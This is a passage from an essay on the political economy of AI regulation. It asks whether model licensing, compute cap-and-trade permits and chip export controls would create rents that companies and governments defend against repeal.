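The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations to verify models. These organisations would hire specialists and build testing facilities that had few other uses, so they would have reason to oppose repeal even if the rule had not raised any developer's share price.

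### Rules that governments have already dropped

Governments have found it easy to drop AI rules so far. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests, and placed duties on cloud companies. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order had not required anyone to get permission, and filing a report gave a company no protection, so repeal saved developers some work without destroying anything they could have sold.

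The Biden administration also issued a rule in January 2025 that Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes as a global licensing regime for closed AI models and the chips behind them. The Trump administration announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so investors had little time to pay for any advantage the rule might have created.

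The June 2026 controls hurt Anthropic rather than protecting it, because it lost sales and its rivals may have gained some. The controls did not keep the company's strongest public models off the market for long, since Anthropic announced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. Rivals gained at most a few months of extra business, so they had little reason to campaign for the controls to return.

These withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to repeal a licence that had sheltered a few companies for ten years. They show that early repeal is possible, and early repeal matters more than usual if protected companies adapt to the rule over time. Easy withdrawal is also a drawback for safety, because a president can discard an executive order quickly even if it is useful.

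### Would a lasting rule be a bad thing?

Some supporters of licensing might welcome the trap because it would make the rules hard to repeal. If a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, the public may want a rule that survives a change of government and a few years without incident, when the danger seems exaggerated. Suppose that licensing costs the public $2 billion a year and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The rule would be worth keeping if it reduced the annual chance of catastrophe by more than one in 5,000. Companies that defended such a rule to protect their profits would also benefit the public.

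This is a good reply to anyone who thinks difficulty of repeal is enough reason to reject licensing, but it is a weaker argument for creating rents deliberately. Nobody can measure a change of one in 5,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened, so a company defending a useless rule could make the same safety argument as one defending a useful rule.

The companies and the public would also care about different parts of the law. A licensed developer profits when the tests are too expensive for a newcomer, but loses money when they delay its own models. It therefore has reason to lobby for high entry costs and lenient treatment of developers that already have a licence. Licensing could last for decades while the safety tests became weaker, leaving the public with higher prices and little protection. An agency with its own funding and technical staff would be better able to prevent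 this, but developers would still have an incentive to lobby for weaker tests.

### Cheaper compliance and faster obsolescence

AI might reduce the cost of complying with AI rules. In "Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI", Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on the 2023 frontier regulation paper, and Kevin Frazier expect future systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply. They suggest that lawmakers could delay some duties until software can carry them out. If automation cut the annual cost in the earlier example from $50 million to $1 million, the challenger would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance instead of 50%. The incumbents' advantage would shrink, so repeal would cost their shareholders less.

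Automation would help much less with a slow or unpredictable regulator. OpenAI had a finished model in June 2026 but could not launch it widely until officials agreed, and better paperwork might not have shortened the wait. A newcomer that needs revenue from its first model may run out of money during such a delay, while an established company can survive on sales of its older models. O'Keefe and Frazier's argument is therefore stronger for a law with clear requirements, such as specified tests and records, than for one that relies on official discretion.

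Rapid technical change could also erode the value of a licence. If competition from newer models halved the $1 billion annual rent each year, the rent would be worth about $1.8 billion at a 5% return, compared with $20 billion if it lasted forever, so shareholders would have far less to defend. Free models from foreign developers could also make a licence less valuable, as app-based cars did to New York's taxi medallions, unless the government also restricted the use of those models.

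Whether this happens depends partly on how the law defines a frontier model. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. As the best models improve, older levels of capability fall outside this definition, so a newcomer could sell a model of last year's quality without a licence. Licensing would then protect incumbents only at the very top of the market. If the law instead set a fixed threshold, more developers would cross it as computing became cheaper, until the law covered ordinary products made by small companies.

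However, a company's advantage from licensing may outlast its models. A company that has won approval ten times knows what the regulator expects and employs people who can win it again. If that experience makes each new approval faster, the company keeps earning the rent as it replaces its models, and investors can capitalize that rent even though each licence soon becomes worthless.

### Expiry dates and reviews

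Lawmakers could write an end date into the licensing law. If investors were certain the $1 billion rent would stop after five years, it would be worth $4.3 billion at the start instead of $20 billion. But they might expect Congress to renew the law. If they saw an 80% chance of renewal every five years, the rent would be worth $11.6 billion, and the developers would have good reason to spend money to raise that chance.

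Regular review is a milder safeguard. In comments on a draft California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends periodic reviews and a capable body to update which models a policy covers. These updates are meant to keep rules suited to new technology, but they could also release developers from a licence they no longer need. Incumbents could benefit too if they persuaded the body to include a rising competitor or exclude their own products. Another proposal, *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, studies licences that change within a system of competing private regulators, and warns that market pressure could produce a race to the bottom.

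If a licensing law expires unless Congress renews it, the protected companies have to win a vote to keep it, whereas a review that only produces recommendations leaves their opponents needing to win a vote to repeal it. Automatic expiry therefore protects better against a trap, but a deadlocked Congress could also let safety tests lapse while they were still needed. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting the testing requirement to expire later than the licensing requirement, so that developers would still have to test their models and publish the results.

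## Compute permits and chip allocations

A tradable compute permit would resemble Tullock's taxi permit more closely than an AI licence does. The government would limit the total computing power that companies could own or use, divide it into permits, and let companies trade them. If the cap were tight, each permit would have its own market price, so economists could observe the rent directly instead of inferring it from a developer's share price. This system is called cap-and-trade, and governments have long used it to control air pollution. Two proposals from 2026 would extend it to AI, one mainly to prevent a catastrophe and the other to save energy and help small companies.

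### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) and delay its arrival until 2040. The group puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5–20%, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

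The plan limits computing power because more of it speeds up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez that if the deal collapsed after years of growth in chip production, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

The participating countries therefore let production of robots and AI computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. (Rodriguez and Cox mention a limit of one doubling a year, which seems to refer to the whole economy.) In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Companies want far more than the cap allows, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The government collects the fees, and an auction would be the natural way to set them. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that most of the money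 goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035.

Phones and home computers might need a cap too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan might add one if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level. It might instead require a redesign that made consumer chips useless for training AI, and leave the redesigned chips uncapped. If those chips could still train AI, they could reduce the value of compute permits.

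### Sixteen trillion dollars of permits

If all 80 million robots needed a $200,000 permit, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy produced in 2025. Compute permits would add another $5 trillion for every $1,000 in the price of a permit for one H100.

The meaning of the $16 trillion depends on how long a permit lasts. A permanent permit that earned a steady rent of $10,000 a year would cost $200,000, as in the taxi example. If the permit lasted only one year, companies would pay $16 trillion every year, and each robot would have to earn more than $200,000 a year above its other costs.

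The sum also depends on how fast the cap grows. Suppose the number of permanent permits quadruples every year, and the rent on each one halves as robots become less scarce. Buyers would then pay $200,000 for a permit only if it earned $110,000 in its first year. A year later it would be worth $100,000, but there would be 320 million permits, together worth $32 trillion. Anyone who had owned a permit for several years would lose little from its repeal. But three quarters of the permits would always be less than a year old, so companies that had just bought them would bear most of the loss.

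These sums could also be far too high. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi lists optimistic economic forecasts among the main objections to the plan and partly agrees with that objection. If robots turned out to be less productive than forecast, companies would bid less for permits and have less to defend.

### A cap on running consumer AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a narrower scheme that would cap the power large companies use each year for inference, or running finished models, to serve consumers. They would exempt training because they think a cap on all AI computation would harm research. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding their limit.

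Bornstein and Bedi would give the permits away, because they fear that companies would move abroad if they had to pay. One way to do this is grandfathering, which follows the formula

A = γH.

Here A is the number of permits a company receives, H is its past use, and γ is a fraction below one. If γ is 0.9, a company that used 1,000 units in the base period gets 900 permits, and a company founded later gets none.

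They choose benchmarking instead:

A = O × B × C.

O is the amount of computation the company performs. B is the power an efficient company would need per unit of computation, and C is an adjustment the regulator could lower for, say, monopolistic behaviour. With C at 1 and B at 0.9, a company performing 1,000 units of computation receives permits for 900 units of power. If its equipment needs only 0.8 per unit, it uses 800 permits and sells 100.

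This allocation method rewards efficiency, but large companies still get the most permits. Bornstein and Bedi intend this because they think it would be unfair to give OpenAI no more permits than a small company such as Harvey AI. A newcomer would do better than under grandfathering, since its allocation would grow with its business, but most of the initial gain would still go to incumbents.

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies in their model would compute less under the scheme. A company pays a for each unit of computation, and k describes how strongly performance responds to extra computation. Without permits, the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units. If permits trade at a price b, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, its use falls from 10 units to 5. The number of free permits a company receives does not affect how much it computes. A company that receives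 12 permits sells seven, one that receives two buys three, and both use five. In this model free permits are only a gift, like the taxi permits that the first holders received in Tullock's example.

However, the proof assumes each company's allocation is fixed, while the benchmarking formula ties it to the company's own use. Suppose permits cost $100 and using one more this year gives a company an extra 0.9 of a permit next year. At a 5% return, that future allocation is worth $86 today, so the extra use costs only $14. Companies would therefore cut back much less than the proof implies. Total use could also keep growing unless the regulator tightened the formula every year, and a loose cap would create little rent and save little energy.

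### Who gains first and who loses from repeal

The table uses the taxi permit's $10,000 rent and 5% return to show who would receive a permit's value, and who would lose if the government unexpectedly ended the scheme just after handing out the permits.

| Type of permit | First gain | Loss from repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, free | First holder: $200,000 | Current holder: $200,000 |
| Permanent, auctioned | State: $200,000 | Current holder: $200,000 |
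| One-year, free to the same company every year | Company: $200,000, mostly as a higher share value | Company's shareholders: $200,000 |
| One-year, auctioned | State: $9,524 at each sale | Current holder: $9,524; state: $190,476 of future revenue |

Auctioning compute permits prevents incumbents from receiving a windfall, but it may make repeal harder to justify. Taxi drivers usually bought their permits from other drivers, whereas a company that bought a compute permit at auction would have paid the government directly and could reasonably ask for a refund. Refunds would be much cheaper for one-year permits.

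Short-term permits do little good if the same companies get new ones every year. The company with 900 grandfathered permits would receive $9 million of rent a year if each permit earned $10,000. Even if its allocation shrank by 10% a year, investors would value the whole series of permits at $60 million, and shareholders would have that value to defend even though no permit lasted longer than a year.

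The European Union's carbon market suggests that governments can withdraw free permits from some companies more easily than from others. From 2005, electricity companies received most of their permits free, but they charged customers for the permits' market value and made large windfall profits. Since 2013, most of them have had to buy permits at auction. Manufacturers, which could more credibly threaten to move abroad, kept most of their free permits. A 2023 law ends free permits for steel, cement and a few other products, but only in 2034.

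Governments have also let permits lose almost all their value. The American law that introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990 stated that they were not property. A permit to emit one ton cost more than $1,000 in late 2005 but only a few dollars by 2011, after court rulings and new pollution rules had made most of the permits unnecessary. Power companies received no compensation. A law creating compute permits could also state that they are not property, which would lower their price from the start.

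### A government that needs the money

Yearly auctions would leave companies with little to lose from repeal, but the government would come to rely on the revenue. A dividend of $45,000 for about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $12 trillion in 2032. If the government sold permanent robot permits and the cap grew fourfold that year, it would raise that amount by selling 60 million new permits. It would have to keep selling permits to keep paying the dividend, which would give it a financial reason to raise the cap even if safety required a freeze. Yearly permits would avoid this problem because the government could collect fees on existing robots.

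The dividend would also give voters a stake in the scheme. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so most people would depend on other income. Repeal would make goods cheaper, but voters might notice the lost payment more than the lower prices, as Crampton feared with Canadian milk. People who had taken out mortgages counting on the dividend would be as exposed as indebted medallion owners.

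Alaska, which considered cash payments in Tullock's example, began paying residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth in 1982. Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore it, but legislators usually approved smaller payments than he wanted. Voters valued the dividend but could not stop politicians from cutting it.

Plan A proposes a deal that is meant to last. Thezvi explains that it rejects a complete shutdown of AI development partly on the view that people would not support one for long without continued progress and a dividend. Companies would have their own reason to defend the deal. Kokotajlo thinks that if it breaks down, any data centres built after it started should be destroyed, so their owners could lose the buildings and chips as well as the permits.

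### Who lobbied over chip exports

American controls on chip exports provide a limited test of these ideas, because they ration AI chips among foreign buyers but nobody can trade the allocations. The AI Diffusion rule, the Biden administration's short-lived licensing regime of January 2025, let 18 close allies buy freely and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Large cloud companies could apply for general permission to put up to 7% of their computing power in any one capped country. This favoured larger companies, much as benchmarking does. A company with 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 in India, while a company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there.

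Nvidia, Oracle and the American chip industry's trade association opposed the rule. Anthropic supported it and asked the Trump administration to tighten it, and Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. Microsoft was large enough to benefit from the general permission and said in January that it could comply. In February, however, it asked the Trump administration to remove the caps because it did not want to lose customers in the capped countries. At least one likely beneficiary had therefore rejected its privilege before the administration withdrew the rule in May.

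The US government later began taking a share of chip sales. In April 2025 it began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China in return for the licences. Politicians from both parties and former security officials objected. The Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, so the American share would have been about $7.5 million.

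In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for the government receiving 25% of the sales. Rules issued in January 2026 limited these exports to half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers. The government took its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing, which offered a way around the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

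Nvidia would gain if the government repealed these controls, because it could sell more chips and keep all the revenue. The government would lose its share of that revenue if it freed the trade or banned it, so it profits from keeping the restriction and selling exceptions. This is close to the rent extraction that Holcombe describes. But even $10 billion of H200 sales would bring the government only $2.5 billion, and annual federal revenue is more than $5 trillion, so the money alone is unlikely to keep the controls in place.

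American companies that buy chips have more to gain from export limits, which leave more chips for them. In 2025 Microsoft, Anthropic and reportedly Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Nvidia lobbied against the bill, and Congress left it out of that December's defence legislation. Nvidia would probably fight a domestic compute cap just as hard, because limiting the chips that companies may use would also limit how many it can sell.
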